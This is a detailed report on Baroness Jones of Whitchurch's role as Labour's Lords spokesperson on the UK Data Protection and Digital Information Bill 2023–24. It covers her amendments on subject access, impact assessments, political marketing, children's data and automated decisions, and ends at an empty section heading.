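# Baroness Jones of Whitchurch as Labour's Lords spokesperson on the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill, 2023–24

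## What was the bill, what part did Baroness Jones play in it, and how did it end?

The Data Protection and Digital Information Bill was a Conservative government bill to loosen the United Kingdom's data protection law. It passed the House of Commons in November 2023 and had finished its committee stage in the House of Lords when the 2024 general election stopped it. Baroness Jones of Whitchurch (Maggie Jones) was Labour's spokesperson on the bill in the Lords. After Labour won the election, she became a minister and introduced the bill's replacement, which is now the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (the 2025 Act).

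### What the government wanted to change

The law at issue is the UK GDPR, the UK's retained version of the European Union's general data protection law, read together with the Data Protection Act 2018. It covers personal data, meaning information about a living person who could be identified from it. That person is called the data subject, and the organisation that decides why and how to use the data is called the controller.

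A controller needs a legal ground from a fixed list, such as the person's consent, to use personal data, and must tell people what it is doing with their data. Data subjects can ask to see the data an organisation holds about them (a subject access request), get mistakes corrected and object to some uses. Stricter rules apply to sensitive data, such as health records, and to automated decision-making, where software takes a decision about someone without meaningful human involvement. Before using data in a risky way, the controller must assess the dangers to the people concerned in a written impact assessment. The Information Commissioner, whose office is the ICO, enforces these rules.

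The government's case for the bill began with the cost of compliance. *Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill*, a House of Commons Library briefing for MPs (Woodhouse and Conway, 2023), reports that the Science Secretary, Michelle Donelan, presented the bill as a chance after Brexit to make a data regime "tailor-made for our needs". It would cut paperwork, give organisations more confidence about using data without consent, and be worth £4.7 billion to the economy over ten years. By the time the bill reached the Lords, the estimate had risen to £10.6 billion.

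The savings were to come from many small relaxations. Clause 5, for example, would have made processing lawful if it was necessary for a purpose on a list of "recognised legitimate interests" kept by ministers. Clause 16 would have ended the duty of some foreign organisations to appoint a UK representative. Ministers denied that any of this lowered protection. Viscount Camrose, the AI minister, who took the bill through the Lords, told peers that helping business did not contradict keeping "the highest standards of data protection", according to *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill*, an account of the debate by Connected by Data, a group that campaigns for the public to have a say over data.

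Personal data flows freely from the EU to the UK because the European Commission has found UK data protection adequate, a finding it can withdraw. Ministers told MPs that they had kept the Commission informed and expected it to keep the finding in place. Peers from several parties were less sure, and several worried that exporters would have to follow both UK and EU rules.

Besides data protection, the bill also covered digital identity checks, cookie banners, nuisance calls, electronic registers of births and deaths, and the sharing of customer data between companies. It would have turned the Information Commissioner's office into a new body, the Information Commission. The part of the bill that caused the most trouble at the end had little to do with compliance costs.

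### From 2022 to the Lords

The government introduced two versions of the bill. It introduced the first on 18 July 2022 and planned its second reading, the debate on a bill's principles, for 5 September. Liz Truss won the Conservative leadership that day, and ministers called off the debate to reconsider the bill. They withdrew it on 8 March 2023 and introduced a largely similar second version the same day.

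The second version had its Commons second reading on 17 April 2023 and was in committee from 10 to 23 May. Labour forced committee votes on its own amendments and lost them all. Woodhouse and Conway describe two, on children's data and the definition of scientific research, that were each defeated by nine votes to six. The government carried the bill over into the next parliamentary session, and it completed its Commons stages on 29 November 2023. Just before the last Commons debate, ministers tabled some 260 amendments, running to about 150 pages, and MPs had only that debate to consider them.

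The Lords received the bill on 6 December 2023. Clause numbers below refer to that version, HL Bill 30. Decision Marketing's *Lords back on track in double boost for data reforms* reported that the bill would have lapsed on 8 March 2024, a year after its first reading, had the government not extended it. The carry-over motion that extended the bill is dated 7 February 2024 in Parallel Parliament's *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill 2022-23*, a timeline on a website that republishes parliamentary records.

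### Labour's team and the second reading

Jones, a former trade union official, became Labour's Lords spokesperson on science, innovation and technology in 2023, which made her responsible for the bill. She was ill for its first major debate in the Lords, the second reading on 19 December 2023, so Lord Knight of Weymouth, a backbencher with interests in education technology, opened for Labour and Lord Bassam of Brighton closed. Their speeches are therefore evidence of Labour's position and only indirectly of hers, though much of what they promised to pursue appears later in amendments under her name.

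In Parallel Parliament's *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill Debate*, Knight said that "a new data protection Bill is needed, but perhaps not this one", though he did not ask the House to reject the bill. He wanted the law updated for AI and complained that the bill gave regulators no new oversight of AI and weakened the few safeguards people had against automated decisions. He also asked for the government's assessment of the risk to EU adequacy. He ended by offering Labour's help in improving the text.

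Bassam was harsher, saying in the closing speech (also on Parallel Parliament) that the bill "tinkers rather than reforms". He objected to vague new grounds for refusing subject access requests, the lack of any definition of "high-risk" processing, and powers for ministers to make more than 40 sets of regulations. He called the late Commons amendments an affront to Parliament. He also said ministers could use the bill to switch off the rules on direct marketing before an election, so parties could email and text voters without their consent.

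Bassam and Knight also discussed another late addition, the power in clause 128 and Schedule 11 to obtain bank data. It would have let the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) send banks notices requiring information about accounts that received benefits, so that it could look for fraud and overpayment without first suspecting anyone in particular. Bassam said the power could reach about 40% of the population, because the state pension counted as a benefit. Knight quoted the Information Commissioner, who accepted the aim but had "not yet seen sufficient evidence that the measure is proportionate". Bassam said Labour was wholly committed to tackling fraud, but quoted its Commons spokesman, Chris Bryant, who had said that "this is not the way to do it".

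The unease went well beyond Labour. Lord Vaux, a crossbencher (a peer of no party), called the bank powers draconian, and the Conservative Lord Kamall wanted more clarity about the rules for them. Lord Clement-Jones, for the Liberal Democrats, said every speaker had expressed concerns. The government gave way fairly soon on one point. Bereaved parents had expected the bill to help coroners obtain a dead child's online data in all cases, but the text covered only suspected suicide. By March Camrose had tabled an amendment to remove the limit, co-signed by Baroness Kidron, the crossbencher who had led the campaign.

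### Grand Committee

Knight had said that he was only a substitute, and Jones took over for the next stage. This was Grand Committee, in which peers go through a bill clause by clause in a room away from the main chamber. It met seven times. UK Parliament's *Lords concludes detailed check of Data Protection and Digital Information Bill* (2024) gives the dates and some of the subjects:

| Sitting (2024) | Subjects included |
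|---|---|
| 20 March | Children's data; "data communities", bodies that would exercise people's data rights for them |
| 25 March | Changes to the UK GDPR |
| 27 March | Automated decisions; publishing details of algorithms in public bodies |
| 15 April | Sending data abroad |
| 17 April | Levies on data holders; business data |
| 22 April | Online advertising; cookies; unsolicited calls |
| 24 April | Computer evidence in court; dead children's internet data; registers of births and deaths |

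UK Parliament's *Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee*, dated 18 March 2024, contains 303 numbered amendments for the start of the committee. Jones's name comes first on 58 of them, which by convention makes them hers, and she signed another 47 in support of other peers. She also gave notice that she would oppose three clauses outright: clause 16, on foreign organisations' representatives, and clauses 114 and 115, on marketing by political parties. These figures exclude amendments that peers added in later lists.

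The total of 58 is only a rough guide to how much she proposed, because the amendments varied in scope. Eighteen of them were all meant to make ministers set certain fees by regulations that Parliament could see and reject. A single amendment, however, could contain a whole scheme, such as the ten principles for the use of algorithms at work that she wanted ministers to take into account.

Jones rarely worked alone. Clement-Jones co-signed 33 of her 58 amendments. Of the 47 that she supported, Kidron led on 33, most of them about children. Baroness Harding of Winscombe, a Conservative, also signed many of those. Camrose tabled 62 amendments for the government, most of them technical. The list suggests a loose alliance of peers from several benches, with Jones as its Labour member, more than a contest between government and opposition.

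The exception was bank data, where none of Jones's amendments touched clause 128 or Schedule 11 and all 19 of Labour's proposals came from Baroness Sherlock. Sherlock would have kept the power to obtain bank data but restricted it. Her proposals would have allowed notices only where there were grounds to suspect wrong payment, and would have excluded pensions. They would also have made a code of practice compulsory, subject to approval by both Houses. Ministers would have had to report each year how many people's data they had obtained without finding fraud or error, and to explain beforehand whether they meant to use AI on the data. Kidron, Clement-Jones, the crossbencher Lord Anderson of Ipswich and Labour's Baroness Chakrabarti went further and gave notice that they would oppose clause 128 altogether.

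An amendment list shows who proposed each amendment but is only a rough guide to who spoke. Still, the other evidence fits the split between Jones and Sherlock. Parallel Parliament's *All 18 Debates between Viscount Camrose and Baroness Jones of Whitchurch* includes the opening day of the committee. The final day's paper, UK Parliament's *Seventh Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee*, starts partway through Sherlock's series of amendments. The government divided the subject in the same way. Camrose wrote to peers about data protection, while another minister, Viscount Younger of Leckie, sent the letter of 14 May answering their questions on bank data.

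Almost nothing that opposition peers propose in Grand Committee gets into a bill, because members cannot vote there. An amendment succeeds only if everyone present agrees to it, so a single objection, including the minister's, stops it. Connected by Data's *Data Policy Digest* (2024) therefore warned its readers to expect a lot of withdrawals. Peers usually move an amendment, make the case for it, hear the minister's reply and withdraw it, which leaves them free to bring the idea back at Report stage, when the whole House can vote.

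To "press" an amendment is to insist on a decision, normally by a vote. Jones could not usefully press anything in Grand Committee, so her withdrawals there don't show how strongly she held a view. Some of her amendments were also "probing" ones, meant to make the minister explain himself. She said as much in her notice against clause 16. Report was the stage at which she could show what she would fight for.

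### How the bill fell

The committee finished on 24 April, and the Lords published the amended text the next day as HL Bill 67. The report stage should have followed within weeks, but no date for it was public at first. DataGuidance's *UK* (2024), a news item of 29 April, said that the timetable was still undecided. The Parallel Parliament timeline, which runs to 22 May, has no date for the report stage either.

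Peers were still preparing for the report stage. The first list, UK Parliament's *Amendments to be Moved on Report*, is dated 16 May and contains 11 amendments. Jones tabled five of them and added her name to a sixth, from Clement-Jones. One of her five would have obliged public bodies to publish details of the algorithms they use. The other four concerned political marketing. They would have removed the clauses she had opposed in committee (by then numbered 116 and 117) and excluded parties from the "soft opt-in", which lets an organisation send messages without fresh consent to people who have dealt with it before. This is the nearest thing to a list of what she meant to take to a vote, but it is an early one, and more amendment papers came out on 20, 21 and 22 May.

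On 22 May the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, called a general election for 4 July. Unpassed bills lapse when Parliament is dissolved, so the government and opposition parties use the last days beforehand, known as the "wash-up", to agree which bills to hurry through. Because there is little time for contested votes, a bill generally needs broad support to be included. Stevens & Bolton's *DPDI Bill washed away* (2024) notes that this wash-up lasted two days. The bill still needed its Report stage and third reading in the Lords, and then the Commons' agreement to any Lords amendments. It had completed none of these stages when Parliament was prorogued, formally ending the session, on 24 May. Dissolution followed on 30 May. Privacy World's *What happened to the UK's Data Protection and Digital Information Bill* (2024) points out that even a re-elected Conservative government would have had to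 start afresh.

The most specific explanation for the bill's omission comes from techUK, the technology industry's trade body. Its *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill falls ahead of the UK General Election* (2024) reports an understanding that members of the Lords failed to agree a way forward on the DWP's late amendments, the bank-data power. Lewis Silkin's *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill dropped* (2024), a law firm's note, gives the same explanation but attributes it to "commentary", so it may only be repeating what others in the field were saying. Neither names the people who refused. The explanation is plausible because peers had attacked the power from every side since December, and the government was still answering questions about it eight days before the election was called.

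*The Data Brief*, written by barristers at 5 Essex Chambers, differed. It found the omission unsurprising given the bill's limited political relevance, and blamed unrelated events rather than the bill's merits. The two accounts can be reconciled. Ministers could have amended the bank-data power or put it to a vote if they had had months, but they had two days, and a dispute over one schedule was enough to stop a bill that nobody badly needed before polling day.

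None of these accounts credits Labour with defeating the bill, and the record gives little reason to. Another law firm, Mishcon de Reya, wrote in *The end of the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill* that until 22 May the bill had seemed "destined to pass" if there was time, because the main opposition largely did not oppose it. This gives too little weight to the number of Labour amendments, but it is right about the bill as a whole. Labour's front bench had set out to change the bill, and even on bank data it proposed limits where others wanted to remove the clause. The House never voted on any of Jones's amendments, and they played no visible part in the outcome.

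### The 2025 Act

At second reading, Bassam had predicted that peers would "all too soon" be back with another data bill. Labour then won the election, and Jones became a junior minister in two departments, one of them the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The new government introduced its Data (Use and Access) Bill in the Lords in October 2024, ten months after Bassam's prediction, and Jones moved the second reading in November, as Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate* records.

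Jones now spoke for the government, as Camrose had, and faced many of the same people. Parallel Parliament's record of one debate on the new bill shows Clement-Jones quoting her words from the April committee and reminding her of an amendment she had tabled there. The two Houses were still passing the bill back and forth the following spring. Parallel Parliament's *All 34 Debates between Lord Clement-Jones and Baroness Jones of Whitchurch* records the pair debating the Commons' changes on 19 May 2025. The bill received Royal Assent on 19 June 2025, and Jones left the government that September.

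## Which data rights did she say the bill would weaken?

Jones thought several clauses would weaken people's data rights, although Camrose repeatedly told the committee that the bill would make data protection law clearer and cheaper to follow without weakening anyone's rights. She intended most of her amendments on data rights to restore what those clauses removed. None of them got into the bill, but Labour left most of the provisions she had criticised out of the 2025 Act.

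### Subject access requests

Under the existing law, a controller can refuse a subject access request, or charge a reasonable fee for it, if the request is "manifestly unfounded or excessive". Clause 9 would have changed the test to "vexatious or excessive". It also listed factors for the controller to weigh, including its own resources and its relationship with the person asking. Requests made in bad faith or to cause distress would have counted as vexatious.

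Hansard's *Grand Committee* (2024) records the debate of 25 March, in which Jones moved Amendment 24 to remove the controller's resources from the test for refusing a request. She accepted that every request costs something to answer, but feared that cost would become the standard excuse for refusing. Her Amendment 26 would have required controllers to produce evidence that any request they refused was vexatious or excessive. She also objected to a remark by John Whittingdale, the minister in the Commons, that a search could be disproportionate if the information was of low importance to the person concerned. Jones asked how a controller could know that, since under the current rules it cannot ask people why they want their data.

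Lord Sikka, a Labour backbencher, used the Post Office scandal to illustrate what could be lost. The Post Office had wrongly accused many sub-postmasters of theft because of faults in its Horizon accounting software. In 2015 a campaign group for sub-postmasters urged its members to make subject access requests. The Post Office answered only in part, but its answers helped to show that it had known about the faults. An organisation in such a bitter dispute would be tempted to call these requests vexatious.

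Camrose replied that the ICO's guidance already let controllers consider their resources, and that the bill already made them give reasons for a refusal. The government was targeting people who sent back-to-back requests to cause disruption, or used requests to get round the rules on disclosing documents in a court case. It did not mean to lower the standard for a "well-intended" request. Jones said that "well intended" would now need defining too, and called the reference to resources "the ultimate get-out clause". She had a point about intentions, because a controller can hardly judge someone's motives without asking about them.

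Peers then asked how much of the bill's promised benefit would come from these changes. During the debate, Camrose's officials passed him a figure of less than 1% of a total of more than £10 billion. Jones asked, "if it is not very much, why are we doing it?" Two days later Clement-Jones said the government had estimated in its costing of the bill that the changes to subject access requests would save £153 million, about half of the £295 million it expected organisations to save on compliance. Jones asked Camrose to explain the discrepancy on the record.

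Camrose (2024) did so in a letter to peers dated 11 April. Both figures had been misleading. The £153 million was the top of a range that started at £9.3 million a year, with a middle estimate of £59.1 million. That middle estimate is a fifth of Clement-Jones's £295 million, well short of half but not trivial. The 1% came from comparing one year of savings with ten years of benefits, and Camrose corrected it to "less than 4%". He also attributed the savings to "limiting the time and threshold" for responding to requests, although in the debate he had refused to accept that the bill lowered the threshold.

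The 2025 Act keeps the old test, "manifestly unfounded or excessive". But it also says a controller need only make a reasonable and proportionate search for the data, an idea taken from clause 12 of the bill, which Clement-Jones had wanted to remove.

Jones did not always want organisations to tell people more. At the same sitting she backed amendments from Harding and others about the open electoral register, the version that councils can sell to businesses. After a tribunal ruling, companies that used it had until 20 May 2024 to write to everyone whose details they held, which Harding put at 24.2 million people. Jones thought the letters unnecessary, because voters can opt out of the open register when they register to vote. This time Camrose defended transparency, saying that companies combined the register with other data to build profiles of people, which voters might not expect.

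### Impact assessments

Article 35 of the UK GDPR, which requires impact assessments for high-risk processing, lists three cases that always count as high-risk: extensive profiling that leads to important decisions, large-scale use of sensitive data, and large-scale monitoring of public places. Clause 20 of the bill would have deleted this list and replaced the impact assessment with a shorter "assessment of high risk processing". Kidron compared the two texts for the committee. Controllers would have had to summarise their purposes instead of systematically describing the processing, and would no longer have had to consider whether the processing was proportionate.

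Clause 17 also used the undefined term "high risk". It would have replaced the data protection officer, an independent adviser whom some organisations must appoint, with a "senior responsible individual". Public bodies and organisations doing high-risk processing would have appointed this person from their own management. Jones's Amendment 81 would have put the three cases from Article 35 into clause 17, and her Amendment 90 would have kept them in clause 20. Both amendments are in UK Parliament's *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill Third Marshalled List of Amendments*.

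The regulator, the Information Commissioner, supported her position. Wiggin's *UK Data Protection and Digital Information Bill update*, a law firm's note, reports that the Commissioner had just published his third set of views on the bill. He had also written to peers to ask for a list of high-risk activities in the bill itself, which Clement-Jones said came first among his "areas of ongoing concern". In the debate of 27 March, also recorded in Hansard's *Grand Committee* (2024), Camrose started to move on without mentioning the request, and Jones interrupted to say how unusual it was for the Commissioner to intervene.

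Camrose said that organisations were best placed to judge the risks of their own work, and that any list in an act could quickly go out of date. Clause 20 would instead have made the ICO publish examples, which would only have been guidance. Jones had already told the committee that the Commissioner wanted a power to keep the statutory list up to date by adding activities with Parliament's approval. Camrose promised to keep talking to the ICO but did not take up the Commissioner's proposal.

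Amendments 99, 100 and 102 would have widened impact assessments to cover all significant automated decisions, the risk of unlawful discrimination under the Equality Act 2010, and whether a competent person with authority to change the decision was really involved in it. Jones cited trade unions, which use the assessments as a basis for consultation when employers introduce new technology. Camrose thought the additions unnecessary because clause 20 already covered any "risks to individuals", which may be right as a reading of the words. But the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which Jones also quoted, was worried that in practice organisations were "unlikely to go beyond minimum requirements".

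Her remaining amendments here, 106 and 108, concerned the duty to consult the ICO before processing that an assessment has shown to be high-risk. Clause 21 would have made this consultation voluntary. Jones argued for keeping the duty mainly because of health data, and quoted the British Medical Association, which called the change a backward step for organisations that handle large amounts of it. Camrose took the amendments to be wider, preserving the duty wherever anyone was at high risk. He ran out of time in the debate, so he answered in his letter. He said the ICO had found that the duty did not lead organisations to share their assessments. The bill would therefore encourage them to come forward by letting the ICO treat consultation as a mitigating factor when considering action against them. This was one of his better answers because it rested on the regulator's experience, though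 that experience does not show that a voluntary system would work any better.

Labour dropped all of these changes. The 2025 Act leaves the list in Article 35, the data protection officer and the duty to consult as they were.

### Representatives of overseas firms

Clause 16 would have abolished Article 27 of the UK GDPR. Article 27 requires many foreign organisations that offer goods or services to people in the UK, or monitor their behaviour, to have a UK representative whom data subjects and the ICO can contact.

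Jones argued that without representatives people would have to pursue their rights with companies abroad, despite barriers of language and culture. The government had not included the change in its public consultation, and other countries were adding such a requirement to their laws as the UK proposed to drop it. She also warned that the change would suggest the UK was eroding its data protection rights, which could lead the EU to reconsider whether UK law was adequate. If UK and EU rules diverged, organisations could also face different rules on either side of the Irish border.

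Camrose said foreign companies would still have to publish contact details in clear language and cooperate with the ICO. He argued that the cost of appointing a representative discouraged trade. Clement-Jones disputed the figures, saying some of the government's original estimates were ten times the market rate. Jones asked whether a company could give people a contact who did not speak their language, and Camrose said this would break the rules.

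He replied well on adequacy, pointing out that the EU had already recognised the laws of several countries with no such requirement. Clause 16 alone was therefore unlikely to make the UK lose its adequacy status. Jones's warning is more persuasive when applied to the whole bill, since the European Commission would judge all of its relaxations together. The 2025 Act did not include the change, and Article 27 remains in force.

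### Political parties and voters' data

The late Commons amendments included two changes that would have helped political parties. Schedule 1 made "democratic engagement" a recognised legitimate interest, so parties and elected representatives could use the data of anyone aged 14 or over without weighing their own interests against that person's. Clause 114, which Bassam had attacked at second reading, created a power to suspend the marketing rules for the same purpose, and clause 115 defined its terms. Jones opposed both clauses and moved Amendment 19 to remove the democratic engagement provisions from Schedule 1.

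Her case was mostly about trust. Voters gave parties and MPs their details in good faith, she said, and did not expect to receive messages about something else. Labour had not asked for the change, and most respondents to the government's consultation had wanted to keep the existing rules. She was "highly suspicious" of a power to switch off the rules appearing so close to an election. Whittingdale had told MPs that the government had no immediate plans to use it, so Jones asked why ministers did not withdraw it and consult properly.

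Camrose argued that a healthy democracy needs parties and representatives to be able to reach voters without unnecessary obstacles. He said a future government might, for example, want to relax the marketing rules where turnout was low. It would first have to consider people's privacy and consult the Information Commissioner, and both Houses would have to approve the regulations. Jones answered that a government with such a plan could bring it to Parliament then. She said she had never found it hard to talk to voters, and that the bill was "not filling a gap that anybody has identified".

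Camrose defended the age limit of 14 by explaining that in some parts of the UK, such as Scotland, people can join the electoral register at that age so that they are ready to vote at 16. He said that children of this age were often politically engaged. When Bassam pressed him, he conceded that 14 would be far too young for most messages of this kind and promised to look for further safeguards. Harding, who is married to a Conservative MP, said she was "horrified" by the clauses. She feared that vulnerable people would stop going to their MPs for help if they thought parties would use their details for campaigning.

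At a later sitting, Jones said more bluntly that it was now clear the Conservatives were the only party that wanted the change. According to Parallel Parliament, she concluded that "if only one party wants it", then only one party would use it. Camrose denied any partisan aim. Jones had warned in March that she would return to the subject at Report stage, and she tabled amendments to do so.

The 2025 Act contains neither the "democratic engagement" ground nor the power to suspend the marketing rules. It extends the soft opt-in to charities. Jones had said in committee that Labour did not mind that change.

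### Children's data

On children, Jones mostly supported Kidron. She backed Amendment 13, to stop ministers from using one of their new powers to lower the protection of children's data, and Amendment 15, so that the bill's reference to direct marketing as a possible legitimate interest would cover only marketing aimed at adults. She co-signed Amendment 96, which would have automatically counted any service children were likely to use as high-risk. She also supported Amendment 146, for a code of practice on education technology, the software schools use for teaching and administration. Kidron had explained earlier in the committee that a school is legally the controller of its pupils' data, but a software company does the processing, often on terms the school cannot negotiate. Jones told Camrose that he could save time by stating in the bill that it did not reduce children's rights, because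 otherwise peers would raise the point on clause after clause. Camrose agreed with the aim but thought existing law was sufficient. In his letter he noted that marketers would still have to weigh a child's age and interests, and that the ICO already had to give children specific attention. The 2025 Act goes further than Camrose would, requiring online services that children are likely to use to take account of their need for greater protection when designing how they handle data.

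### Collective rights

Few people have the time or confidence to pursue a large organisation over their data, and two proposals in committee would have let others do more of this for them. Kidron proposed one of these, an amendment included in UK Parliament's *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill Amendments*. It defined a "data community" as a body to which members assign particular data rights for it to exercise collectively. Delivery drivers, for instance, could have had one body request and compare the data a company held on all of them.

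Jones put her own name to the other, Amendment 154. An organisation can already complain on behalf of someone who has authorised it to. The amendment concerned complaints on behalf of people in general, when no particular person has come forward. The Data Protection Act 2018 gave ministers a power to allow these complaints. The amendment, as printed in UK Parliament's *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill Fifth Marshalled List of Amendments*, would have required ministers to use that power within three months of the bill's passage. The Open Data Institute (ODI), which studies ways of sharing data, supported the change in its briefing for the committee. Jones said some people kept quiet because they thought they would lose their job or face discrimination at work if they complained.

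In his letter, Camrose supported data communities but offered no legislation. He pointed out that people could already delegate their rights or exercise them together, and said that a legal definition, with a code and a registration scheme, might burden a young sector before anyone had consulted it properly. Jones welcomed the general support but maintained that a data community was a distinct kind of body, and that the ICO could take the lead in clarifying rights and setting standards. She then described Amendment 154 as a deadline for the ICO to do that work. Her description was wrong, or at least imprecise, because the amendment set a deadline for ministers and dealt with complaints, not data communities.

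Clement-Jones quoted this passage back to her on 16 December 2024, when she was a minister, while complaining that the new bill left out data communities. The 2025 Act does not provide for them, and it does not require ministers to let organisations complain without a particular person's authority.

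## What did she want the bill to do about automated decisions and AI?

Jones wanted stronger safeguards for people affected by automated decisions, but she did not try to keep the existing rule, which prohibited automating significant decisions in most cases. Lord Bassam presented most of her amendments on automated decisions on 25 March 2024. She spoke to the rest herself two days later, when the debate was mainly about ministers' powers. On other questions about AI, she made few proposals of her own and usually backed Kidron's.

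### Article 22 and Clause 14

When the Lords debated the bill, Article 22 of the UK GDPR gave people a right not to be subject to a decision taken solely by software if it had a legal or "similarly significant" effect on them. Rejection for a job or a loan would usually count. The right did not apply if the decision was necessary for a contract with the person, another law authorised it, or the person had explicitly consented. An organisation relying on one of these exceptions still had to provide safeguards, such as human review.

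Suppose an employer's software scores a woman's application for a warehouse job and rejects it before anyone has read it. Under Article 22, the employer needed one of the exceptions to do this. It might have argued that, with thousands of applicants, it could not offer anyone a contract without automatic sifting, but it had to be able to make that case.

Clause 14 would have replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D. It defined a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement" and generally allowed such decisions. Tight conditions would have remained only for decisions that used special categories of data, such as health or ethnic origin. In other cases the organisation would have had to tell people about the decision, let them argue against it and arrange a human review on request. The employer could therefore have let its software reject the woman without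 needing an exception, and she would have had to complain herself.

Clement-Jones objected that the clause did not specify when the person affected would learn of the decision, how soon a human would have to review it or how thorough that review would be. Kidron added that software could be used to draw conclusions about people from their neighbourhood or shopping habits, which are not special categories of data. In the debate of 27 March, recorded in Hansard, Clement-Jones said that employers in the EU cannot use solely automated decisions. This was an overstatement, because the EU's version of Article 22 has the same contract exception.

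Camrose openly wanted more automated decisions. He told peers on 25 March that the existing safeguards amounted to "quite a lot of uncertainty", which put organisations off using the technology. He expected clearer rules to make automated decisions safer and more common, and so to raise productivity. Clement-Jones later replied that the government itself had estimated that the changes on AI and machine learning would save only about £7.3 million. However, that figure covered compliance costs, while Camrose was mostly claiming a gain in productivity.

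### The amendments that Bassam presented

All the amendments in the table were in Jones's name. Bassam moved 36 and 41 and spoke to the others, as Hansard records.

| Amendment | What it would have changed | What it could have meant for the job applicant |
|---|---|---|
| 36 and 37 | Added "including profiling" and "including a decision based on profiling" to Article 22A | The safeguards would expressly cover a rejection based on a score predicting how well she would do the job |
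| 40 | Counted human involvement as meaningful only if the reviewer had the competence, training and authority to change the decision, and understood the data | A recruiter who simply clicked to confirm the score would not count |
| 41 | Banned decisions based on data processing that breached the Equality Act 2010 | Discrimination by the software would expressly break data protection law as well as equality law |
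| 49 | Extended the safeguards to decisions "solely or partly" based on automated processing | She could ask for a review even if a recruiter had considered the score |
| 109 | Kept section 14 of the Data Protection Act 2018 and added a right to a personalised explanation | She might learn why the software had rejected her in particular |

Bassam also asked for a special assessment of algorithms used at work, and for contracts to stop being a ground for automated decisions based on special categories of data. He said people rarely get to negotiate the terms of a contract and could be trapped in an unfair one. More generally, he argued that a faulty automated system at the DWP could do enormous damage because more than 22 million people receive benefits from the department.

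For Amendment 109 he relied on the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI. Its research had found that the public wanted more openness about automated decisions. Legal analysis it commissioned had concluded that the general explanations required by existing law were not enough for people to understand how a decision had affected them. The drafting was less convincing than this evidence, because section 14 deals with decisions that a law requires or authorises, and the amendment did not clearly extend it to an ordinary employer choosing between applicants.

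Camrose called nearly all of these amendments unnecessary, and on some he had a good case. Employers already had to obey the Equality Act, and mentioning one act in the bill could raise doubts about others. Article 22A already required organisations to consider the role of profiling when judging whether a human had been meaningfully involved. He rejected Amendment 49 because partly automated decisions already involved a human and remained subject to the general rules on fairness and transparency.

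Camrose was less persuasive on Amendment 40. He said that what counted as meaningful involvement would depend on the context, and that ministers could clarify it later by regulations. That left the most important term in the clause undefined for now. He did say that a "cursory or rubber-stamping exercise" would not be enough. Bassam thought the minister had admitted that a solely automated decision was a rubber-stamped one, and said this "gave the game away". He seems to have misunderstood Camrose's point, which was that a recruiter's rubber stamp would not deprive the applicant of her safeguards. That was close to what Labour wanted, but Amendment 40 would have put it in the law, whereas Camrose only said it in a speech.

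### Principles for the workplace

Jones spoke to Amendment 59 on 27 March. It would have required ministers to consider ten "digital information principles at work" when making regulations about automated decisions. Under these principles, algorithms should make work better and should not be a means of surveillance. Workers and their representatives should know when an algorithm is in use and why, and employers should consult them before and while using one that could significantly affect them. They should also be able to reach a human, have decisions reviewed and get a written explanation. The full text is in UK Parliament's third list of amendments.

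Camrose had argued that the technology was too new for detailed rules. Jones answered that these were "timeless principles" that would hold however the technology developed. Kidron supported her by describing a relative who had left a well-paid job after his employer put surveillance software on his computer. He had been at the top of the bonus list but said he felt like "a cog in a machine".

The amendment would have done less than Jones suggested when she said it put human contact "at the heart of any new processes". It would have placed a duty on ministers but given workers no new rights against their employers. Unless ministers made regulations, the principles would have had no legal effect, so a rejected applicant could not have used them to challenge the decision.

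Camrose said that employment, equality, human rights and data protection law, and possibly health and safety law, already protected workers, and that specialist tribunals could enforce their rights at work. Organisations also had to tell people about solely automated decisions and give them meaningful information about the logic behind them. This was a substantial answer to the charge that Clause 14 left workers unprotected. It did less to address a problem Bassam had raised, because an applicant who has only a general account of how the software works may not know that she has grounds for a claim.

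### The dispute over "vary"

Article 22D would have let ministers use regulations to change the safeguards "by adding or varying" them. The House of Lords Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee's *10th Report of Session 2023–24* (2024) examined this and other powers in the bill. Jones told peers that the government had assured the committee that the power could not weaken people's protection because it did not allow ministers to remove the safeguards in Article 22C. Neither the committee nor Jones was convinced. "Surely 'vary' means that the safeguards can move in either direction," she said.

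Her Amendment 58 would have banned regulations that reduced the protection in Article 22C. Amendment 73 would have done the same for the parallel rules on law enforcement. She also supported Kidron's Amendment 57, which would have stopped ministers from lowering the protection of children's data when they changed these articles.

Camrose said that ministers could add safeguards, vary the existing ones and remove any that they had added themselves, but could not remove those in the bill. This did not meet her objection, because regulations could, for example, have kept the job applicant's right to human review but given her only a few days to ask for it. When Camrose started to move on, Jones interrupted to ask whether he had finished with her amendments. In one of his few concessions on automated decisions, he then accepted that varying the safeguards risked diminishing them, said this was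 not the intention and promised to keep looking for a way to deal with the concern.

Even so, her two amendments would have blocked only one of the ways ministers could reduce protection. Article 22D would also have let them decide what counted as meaningful human involvement and which decisions had a significant effect. If regulations had treated a recruiter's quick glance as meaningful, the applicant would have lost the safeguards without any change to Article 22C. Clement-Jones's amendments would have let ministers use these powers to bring more decisions within the safeguards but not to take any out. He said a minister could declare, for example, that a decision like the algorithmic grading of A-levels during the pandemic had no significant effect.

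Camrose defended all these powers by arguing that technology would change and organisations would then need legal clarity. Ministers would have to consult the Information Commissioner before making regulations, and both Houses would have to approve them. Jones thought this was not enough, because Parliament has so little opportunity to scrutinise regulations effectively.

### "Where are the outcomes written?"

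During the same debate, Camrose denied that Clause 14 loosened any safeguards. He said the bill would be "less prescriptive and more adaptive" and would focus on outcomes. Harding said she did not understand how being less prescriptive could strengthen safeguards. Camrose replied that fixed rules encourage organisations to follow a process, while a focus on outcomes encourages them to take responsibility for the results. Kidron asked him to make children's safety one of the required outcomes.

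Jones then asked, "Where are the outcomes written? What are we measuring this against?" She said she liked the idea but presumed there was a list somewhere to which children's rights could be added. Camrose, the minister, answered that "there is no single list of outcomes for the whole Bill". He hoped the Bill's philosophy would become clear as peers went through the clauses.

The question was effective because the safeguards in Clause 14 dealt with process. They would have required the employer to inform the applicant, hear her objections and review the decision, but they set no standard for how fair or accurate the employer's software had to be.

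### Did Labour want to delete the clause?

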